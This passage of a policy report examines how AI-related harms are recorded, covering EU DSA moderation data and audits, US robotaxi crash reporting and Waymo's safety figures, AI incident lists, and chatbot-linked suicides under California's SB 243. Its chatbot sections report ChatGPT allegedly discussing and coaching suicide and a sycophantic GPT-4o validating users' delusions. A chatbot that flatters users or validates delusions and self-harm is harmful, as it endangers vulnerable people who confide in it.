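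Papaevangelou and Votta found that automated detection was associated with faster decisions. On TikTok, manually detected posts in France typically waited more than 30 days for a decision. Platforms may send the hardest cases to people, so this does not show that automation would have handled the same posts faster without more mistakes. X's data could not be used to compare the two methods, because X claimed to have moderated every post manually on the day it appeared. Shahi and colleagues found that X still reported zero delay a year later.

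These errors do not mean that X moderated worse than its competitors. HateAid recorded high removal rates on X, and a company can remove illegal posts promptly while filing poor records of its decisions.

Sekwenz and colleagues found similar contradictions in later data from Instagram. They compared the number of account terminations in each transparency report with the number in the database for the same period.

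| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The comparison also covered the first report, but the database had opened only days before that reporting period ended. Some of the later differences may come from definitions, because Instagram used "termination" in one place and "restriction" in the other. Even so, the numbers differ by more than five million accounts in every row, which is too much for an outsider to use either number with confidence.

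### The Commission's case for the database

The European Commission argues that the database lets the public follow moderation decisions almost in real time and helps monitor illegal and harmful content. Anyone can download the records, so researchers can study them without the platforms' permission. The contradictions in X's filings support this argument, since outsiders could not have found them from X's transparency report alone. Papaevangelou and Votta also conclude that, despite its defects, the database lets more people examine how platforms moderate.

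To improve the data, the Commission required platforms to use common templates for their transparency reports from July 2025, and it adjusted the database to match. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. All eight social networks they studied still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was about 31 days, although the Act requires filing "without undue delay". Snapchat and LinkedIn filed with practically no delay, so prompt reporting is feasible.

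The study also found a problem with the user counts needed to calculate removals per user. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Adding every Dutch business and a month's foreign tourists would bring the number of possible users to only about 28.5 million. If YouTube counted some people more than once, its removals per user would look too low. A rate per post would be more useful, but the database does not count posts that platforms leave alone.

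Totals for the whole database are an especially poor guide to speech on social networks. Google Shopping filed more than a billion of the 1.49 billion statements in the first 100 days, and many of the latest statements concern unsafe products and missing consumer information.

Older records are also becoming harder to obtain. Under the European Commission's retention policy, the daily files stay online for 18 months and summary statistics stay on the public dashboard for five years. Researchers who did not save the early files would therefore struggle to repeat the first studies. By contrast, researchers can still use HMDA records from the early 1990s to study long-term changes in lending.

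### What the independent audits check

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year. They choose and pay the auditor. Zornetta analysed the first 19 audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024. The duty to file statements applied to 17 of the audited services. Auditors cleared ten of these, faulted five, and gave no verdict on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission was already investigating them.

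Some of the auditors' findings were useful. YouTube had missed its own four-day target for 14% of its statements. Booking.com had not always sent statements to its users or the Commission, and a software fault had stopped some of the Apple App Store's statements from reaching the database.

But few auditors systematically compared the database with the transparency reports. X's auditor found that X complied with the filing duty, even though X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms but recorded no automated decisions in the database. Zornetta infers that the auditor focused more on whether X had filed statements than on whether they were accurate. New York City's reviews of hiring audits had a similar weakness.

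Zornetta recommends requiring auditors to compare the two sources and platforms to explain how their totals relate to individual records. This would catch contradictions like X's, but it would not reveal harmful posts that stayed up, because they are missing from both sources.

The second round of audits, in 2025, had some of the same problems. A comparison by KPMG, an accounting firm that itself audits platforms under the Act, found that transparency reporting was still a recurring difficulty. In 43% of the audit reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. This duty matters for the Warsaw video described earlier because the platform's reply may be the only document an outsider receives about its decision to leave the video up.

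A company's choice of auditor can affect how strict the audit is. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then hired another firm, BDO, instead of working through FTI's recommendations. Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and the Act limits how long an auditor may work for the same platform. Google kept EY for its second audit, which covered June 2024 to May 2025. X's second audit covered late August 2024 to June 2025 (X, 2025), and the different periods make the results harder to compare.

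### What systemic-risk assessments add

The same large companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year, including illegal content, damage to elections and harm to children. This duty can cover the case of the girl and her dieting videos, because a company has to consider how its service affects users even if it has removed nothing. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that regulators are now testing the assessments on child safety and addictive design.

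But a company can discuss a risk without measuring it. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram's first assessment listed many precautions, such as reducing the reach of borderline posts, but didn't show how well they worked or connect them to its moderation figures. They also could not find a category in Instagram's moderation records that matched its discussion of election interference. LinkedIn's filing shows that the database has had such a category, so part of the problem may be how Instagram classified its decisions.

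AliExpress, an online marketplace, illustrates the difference between keeping records and reducing harm. Its auditor found that it met its duty to file statements, and Kaushal and colleagues found its explanations more specific than those of other platforms. Yet the Commission preliminarily found in 2025 that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

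Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national authorities searched the first round of risk assessments for the most prominent and recurrent risks. The third round appeared in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet has built a searchable library of them.

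The public has billions of records of restrictions but few figures on harmful recommendations. The availability of data explains this better than political indifference does. Platforms already log each removal as a single event, but nobody has agreed on how to count harm from a series of lawful videos. The risk assessments are evidence that lawmakers were not indifferent to harms that removals do not capture.

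In August 2026, the Commission extended the rules for very large services to ChatGPT by designating it as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, explains that ChatGPT can search the web and that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. The choice of category affects what the public will learn, because search engines have to assess risks and undergo audits, but auditors did not apply the duty to file statements to Google Search or Bing. ChatGPT will therefore presumably not have to file them for its search service. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, which is around December 2026 for ChatGPT.

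### Researchers' access to platform data

To see the content behind a statement of reasons, researchers have to use Article 40 of the Act, which is the route the European Commission recommends. Article 40 requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data, and lets approved researchers request other data to study systemic risks.

By late 2026, platforms and regulators were still arguing over how researchers' access to data should work. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data too burdensome (Iyer, *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*, 2025). On July 16, 2026, it accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher access duties. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months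 to carry out the plan, so researchers may not see all the changes until January 2027. Weller considers the access rules helpful but imperfect, according to Bruns.

The meaning of "data" is also in dispute. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's detailed rules on access define the word, and argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. Such a dataset might be enough to compare removal rates between countries. But to study the harm to the girl in the earlier example, a researcher would need the sequence of videos that the app showed to individual teenagers, with their consent, and some information about their health before and afterwards. The platform has the video sequences but probably not the health information, so even with full access to its data, the researcher would also need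 a survey or medical study.

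## Driverless-car crashes and general lists of AI incidents

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for road safety, decided that its existing records were inadequate for finding defects in automated cars and ordered companies to file new ones. It did not have to wait for Congress, so its order is a good test of whether a regulator with the will and the legal power can stop relying on old data. NHTSA partly succeeded, but it reused most of the categories of ordinary crash reporting and did not ask how many miles the cars had driven.

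### The 2021 order on crash reports

Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning" reports about some deaths and injuries. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), these did not help because they arrived quarterly, covered only cases in which someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automated driving. Companies that operated such vehicles without making them also generally did not have to file.

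NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under a power it already had in road-safety law. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays attentive.

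A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This window includes crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting deadlines.

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
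|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Following month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Following month | No report |

The fine for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, many times New York's maximum under its hiring law.

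NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second added a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third, in 2025, extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five and ended the requirement to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. Companies had complained that one-day reports required staff to be available at weekends, and NHTSA conceded that it often did not follow up for several days.

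The order took most of its categories from ordinary crash reporting. Police and crash researchers already recorded injuries, airbag deployments and towed vehicles, and NHTSA notes that its own crash databases publish most of the kinds of information on the form. The order mainly added a question about whether the automation was on and a broader definition of a crash, which includes minor damage that most police records leave out.

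Companies only have to report crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator can learn of a crash from the car's sensors, but a carmaker may never hear about a crash involving a car it sold years ago. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from a call by federal investigators a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. A carmaker that collects more data from its cars may therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe. Consumer Reports also objects that companies can ask to keep the written description of a crash confidential.

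### Who publishes the miles driven

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. Some states have their own reporting rules.

In 2026, NHTSA decided not to add mileage to the data it collects under its crash-reporting order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, which the agency did not design for comparing companies. NHTSA argues that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and increase the reporting burden, and that investigators can request mileage when they need it.

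A lack of data cannot explain this decision, because robotaxi companies know how far their cars have driven. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complains that the crash data are of limited use without the number of vehicles or miles driven. But it also objected to the reporting burden of a proposed voluntary programme in which companies that reported data and accepted public disclosure could have received exemptions from vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

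The evidence so far favours the political account of what oversight measures, though inertia also played a small part. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would have made new reports hard to compare with old ones, even though those went back only five years.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. The rates were 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo calculates a 95% reduction.

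Waymo's crash data come from the reports it files under the federal order. The human baseline comes from police records and state estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo's researchers then made several adjustments.

- They left out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison.
- They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes.
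- They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, and the miles of both are in the denominator. Counting it once would make people look much safer than they are.
- They raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The last adjustment is the easiest to challenge, because it is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. It assumes that police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes. Without it, the human rate is 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

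The choice of baseline matters more in comparisons between cities. Waymo had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Its reduction relative to human drivers was still larger in San Francisco, at 90% against 71%, because the human crash rate there is more than three times as high.

Another objection is that the baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is fair for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average driving, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different baseline. Waymo says there are no public figures on the miles driven by sober drivers or taxis, which that calculation would require. The available mileage data are also annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts also point out that the cars use only urban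 roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate of them in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they could both be right. Together, they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver does. Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

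Matching the police records also removed some harm from the comparison. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the robotaxi counts as involved under the federal order if anyone alleges that it contributed. Police data do not count vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo leaves such crashes out.

### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,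 the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

If a car enters a closed lane and hits nothing, the company has no crash to report, even if a construction worker had to jump out of the way. In May, NHTSA had rejected a suggestion that it collect near misses, because of the extra burden. The freeway incidents could not affect Waymo's 82% figure either, since its comparison leaves out freeways.

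Other problems are also hard to see in crash data. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) describes robotaxis that failed to stop for school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. A stopped robotaxi that delays an ambulance may harm a patient several streets away. NHTSA is planning tests of how automated cars behave and hopes to complete them before President Trump's term ends.

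Mileage is also a poor denominator for these failures. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million freeway miles, encounters 400 lane closures, and enters closed lanes 20 times. The cars got one in every 20 closures wrong, but their error rate looks low when reported as two per million miles.

### Lists that rely on the news

No agency collects reports on AI harms in general. The best-known substitutes are the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports of the same event into one entry, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both draw heavily on news reports. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that the OECD's monitor lists thousands of harms, including car crashes and harms from deepfakes and health chatbots.

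General lists of AI incidents can include events that no official form covers, such as a robotaxi at a police roadblock, so Ojewale and colleagues class the AI Incident Database as a tool for discovering harms. It is much less suited to measuring how common those harms are, because an event generally has to interest a journalist before it is listed. Someone must also notice the harm, connect it to AI and be willing to talk about it. Crashes are easier to notice because they leave wreckage and witnesses, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

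Suppose AI systems cause ten serious crashes and 20,000 unfair job rejections in a year. If journalists cover half the crashes and one in 2,000 of the rejections, a list based on news coverage will contain five crashes and ten rejections. Rejections will look twice as common as crashes, even though they are 2,000 times as common.

The lists therefore probably contain too many dramatic events at famous companies and too few small harms that happen to many people. They are likely to be least complete where few reporters cover technology. Even their coverage of car crashes must be selective, since NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, and journalists rarely cover collisions that minor. Researchers could estimate this bias by matching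 the lists' entries to the federal reports and calculating the share of crashes the lists include at each level of severity. Laws that make model developers report incidents may reduce the dependence on journalists, though only for the harms those laws cover.

### Santoro's denominator argument

Santoro, a management professor who advises a project to improve the analysis of such lists, argues that nobody can interpret a count of harms without a denominator. If reported AI harms double, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or people may be getting better at detecting or reporting failures.

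Suppose a list records 100 incidents in a year when people use AI systems 10 million times. The next year, it records 200 incidents, and people use the systems 30 million times. Incidents have doubled while use has tripled, so the recorded rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million uses to 6.7. A headline that reported only the doubling would wrongly suggest that each use had become less safe.

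Knowing the denominator is still not enough if the share of incidents that reach the list changes. Suppose the list captured 10% of incidents in the first year.

| | Incidents listed | Share captured | Actual incidents | Actual rate per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second year, same coverage | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 67 |
| Second year, better coverage | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 33 |
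| Second year, worse coverage | 200 | 5% | 4,000 | 133 |

In the last row, AI has become more dangerous per use even though the recorded rate has fallen. Dividing a news-based count by the amount of use would not show the increase in danger, even if use were measured perfectly.

The federal order supplies data on driverless-car crashes but not on miles driven. Santoro therefore overstates what mandatory reporting provides when presenting driverless cars as the exception, where it makes both observable. Waymo's crash rate can be calculated because the company chooses to publish its mileage. If a competitor had a higher crash rate but kept its mileage private, the federal reports would not reveal that.

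In other fields, it may be unclear what to count. Santoro's hardest case is health care, where the denominator could be every output of a model, every clinician's decision in response to one, or every patient visit during which a model is running. Suppose ten patients come to harm in a hospital with 1,000 such visits, 4,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs. The rate is one in 100 visits, one in 400 decisions or one in 20,000 outputs. The last figure would suit the software's vendor, but most of those outputs may never have reached a clinician.

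### When regulators can act without a rate

Santoro's argument is convincing about trends, but a regulator often has to decide whether a particular fault needs fixing. California did not need to know how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly before it acted. If a robotaxi drives into a construction site, every car with the same software may have the same fault, whereas one person's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. A few cases can therefore justify a recall, and NHTSA uses its crash reports this way.

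Waiting for a rate can also take too long when the harm is rare and severe. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a particular kind of disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 million miles, at the 95% confidence level. To get a precise figure, a regulator would have to wait for some of these disasters to happen. More people can also be harmed even as the rate falls. If incidents double while use triples, hospitals and courts still have twice as many cases.

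The regulator needs a rate again when it has to compare the remedy with the alternatives. After the freeway ban, some passengers will have taken slower routes on city streets, and others will have gone by freeway with a human driver. Whether that made them safer depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash on freeways, a comparison Waymo has not yet published.

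## Chatbots and suicide: a harm without an established record

When news organisations began to link suicides to chatbots in 2023, US law did not require chatbot companies to report such deaths, and official suicide records had no field for chatbot use. Most public evidence has since come from lawsuits, journalists, a few clinical studies, and estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published voluntarily in October 2025. Newer state laws on frontier models require reports of some incidents, but those laws concern catastrophes rather than individual suicides.

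### What death and injury records contain

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identifies suicides in death-certificate data by the codes for underlying cause of death. These codes record how a person died but do not include what they had been reading or whom they had talked to.

State officials collect more detail for the CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System from coroners' and police reports. The South Carolina Department of Public Health's *SCVDRS Incident Report*, a form dated January 2026, includes a question about whether the person had recently disclosed suicidal thoughts, with boxes for a partner, another relative, a health care worker, a friend or colleague, a neighbour, and "person(s) via social media or other electronic means", but none for a chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided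 in the chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Unless investigators had read those conversations, a form like South Carolina's would make it appear that she had told nobody.

An official can still mention a chatbot under "other" or in the form's free-text narrative. Researchers can search these narratives by computer, and *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (2026) tested language models on narratives of deaths from 2020 and 2021. Searching narratives from later years for chatbot names would give only a minimum count, because it would find only cases in which someone had examined the person's phone and written down what they found. The count would also lag by years. The CDC published its report on 2022 deaths in 2025, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

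Hospital data arrive much faster. About 83% of US emergency departments send records to a federal system, usually within 24 hours of a visit. The CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* analyses these records by sex and age group, but that breakdown cannot show whether a chatbot played a role. Poison centres organise their records by substance, and product-injury reports mostly concern physical goods, so neither has an obvious place to record a conversation with a chatbot.

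National totals might not show an effect either. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2022. If chatbots contributed to 100 additional deaths a year, the total would rise by 0.2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Deaths and lawsuits since 2023

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists publicly reported cases. In one, a Belgian man died after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. In another, an American teenager died in November 2023 after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. By April 2025, she was supporting a California bill on companion chatbots (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

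In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), he had mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and the chatbot had mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

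The 377 messages show that OpenAI held relevant data before the public had any. If its systems had found a known child abuse image, federal law would have required OpenAI to report it to the CyberTipline. It had no such duty for self-harm, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that the company did not refer these cases to the police, citing privacy. This is reasonable for individual referrals, since a police visit can frighten someone in crisis and may deter others from talking, but it does not prevent the company from publishing totals.

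Without official totals, researchers counted press reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used stricter criteria and, after removing duplicates and composite stories, counted one case from 2024 and three from 2025.

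Inquests can produce better evidence about a single death. In March 2026, an English coroner's court heard that a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about suicide hours before he died (The Guardian, *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT*, 2026). But such evidence is available only if someone finds the conversation and presents it to the court.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale figures. The numbers of people below are based on about 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used for the same calculation.

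| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

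To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often real conversations met them. It warned that small differences in method could change the results considerably and that later figures might not be comparable. It accepted some false positives to miss fewer people at risk, but did not publish its error rates.

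As with Amazon's scan for abuse images, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose 500,000 of the 800 million users actually wrote about suicidal plans in a given week. A detector that recognised 80% of them, and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, would flag 400,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The total would be about 1.2 million, the same as OpenAI's figure but more than twice the true number. Detectors can also err in the other direction, and OpenAI said in an earlier statement that its safeguards sometimes failed because a classifier underestimated how serious a message was.

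Even a perfect detector would measure only what people write to ChatGPT, not how it affects them. A person who has been suicidal for years may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, and the conversation may help, do harm or make no difference. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to track what happens to similar people who use different chatbots or none. OpenAI has the conversations but usually cannot know whether a user later went to hospital or died.

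OpenAI also estimated that an updated version of GPT-5, then its default model, gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as undesirable is partly a matter of judgment. The answers probably did improve, but nobody has shown how many deaths this prevented.

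### Clinical records and reports from users

A Danish study came closer to measuring what happened to people. Researchers searched psychiatric patients' electronic records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients, read them independently, and judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences, according to PsyPost. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

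Staff kept the records for patient care and had no instructions to ask about chatbots. A patient appears in the study only if the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, believes there are many more cases than the study found, and Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes mentioning chatbots. As with lists of AI incidents, better reporting may explain part of the increase. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a single-patient case report, recommends that clinicians ask about chatbot use when they take a history. If they did so routinely, later studies could also count patients who used chatbots without apparent harm.

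*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is a British analysis of reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers used these reports because "no surveillance data were available". Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a death by suicide.

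People chose to report because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so 55% is not the share of chatbot users who develop delusions. The researchers could not verify diagnoses, and they describe the study as an early search for warning signs. The reports also differed depending on who filled in the form. Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in accounts from relatives and others than in those from users. Some users may not have recognised their own isolation, or relatives may have reported the more serious cases. Only other people could report the four deaths, so a similar form would miss someone who died without anyone close knowing about the chatbot.

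Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. Morrin and colleagues note the timing but add that growing chatbot use could explain it.

Experiments can isolate a chatbot's behaviour more easily. Researchers send it messages from an imaginary person at risk and grade the replies. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed this research for Crisis Text Line, an American helpline. Nearly all the studies used single messages that researchers had written without young people in mind. Chatbots did much worse when the person revealed the risk indirectly or gradually, as adolescents often do. The reviewers concluded that chatbots' real effect on young people's suicide risk "remains unknown".

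### What California's SB 243 will count

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on October 13, 2025. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also creates a new record. From July 2027, operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The only figure they must supply is the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts.

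The referral count, like the European Union's count of removed posts, can rise whether safety has improved or worsened. A chatbot that fails to recognise distress will issue few referrals and look safe. Comparing companies will also be difficult because, as *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out, products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways.

SB 243 requires companies to report how many referral notices they issue, not how many people receive them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Under the law, his conversations could have added more than 100 referrals to the company's total, and the report would not have shown that he died.

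According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular independent audits. The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have been the most revealing, because it measured how the product behaved. It would have needed a careful definition, since a chatbot also mentions suicide when it recommends a suicide hotline.

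The final law does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* explains why such requirements are hard to meet. Developers need realistic clinical conversations to build a good detector, but removing patients' identifying details can also remove the context that makes the conversations useful.

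### State lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The suits rely on consumer protection law, under which a state can generally argue that a company deceived its customers, without the state having to estimate how many were harmed.

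OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

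Lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal records, as the Workday case did in hiring. But the suicide cases come from families who found the chatbot conversations and were willing to sue, so they are not a representative sample.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand information without waiting for a family to sue. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) describes an inquiry the agency opened into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. Among other things, the agency asked how the companies measured and monitored harm to children and teenagers. The answers could help it compare their methods, but a one-off inquiry does not create a yearly public record.

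### Why public figures came so late

A lack of attention explains some of the delay. At least two deaths had occurred by the end of 2023, but California's bill came after Garcia sued, and the governor signed it within a year of her lawsuit. Lawmakers have remained interested. The state Senate passed a follow-up bill 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026), and in September 2026 the governor signed further laws on children's use of technology, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

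The absence of a legal duty explains more than missing data does. OpenAI was already flagging messages about self-harm before Raine's death in April 2025, but it published no overall estimate until October. Missing data also doesn't explain well why SB 243 leaves out the number of detections, because OpenAI published an estimate based on its own detection two weeks after the governor signed the law. The legislature chose the narrower count, but the available evidence does not show whether the reason was lobbying, privacy or doubts about accuracy.

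These dates give the political account some support, since lawmakers created a new record soon after the harm became prominent. But the record measures the harm poorly, and the data account better explains part of the reason. Companies hold the conversations, and coroners and health departments hold the death records. SB 243 will not connect them, because it bars operators from including information that identifies users in their reports. A confidential study could match the two, much as the Federal Reserve joined Social Security records to credit files, but only if the researchers had access to both.

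## Frontier models: what safety laws and developers record

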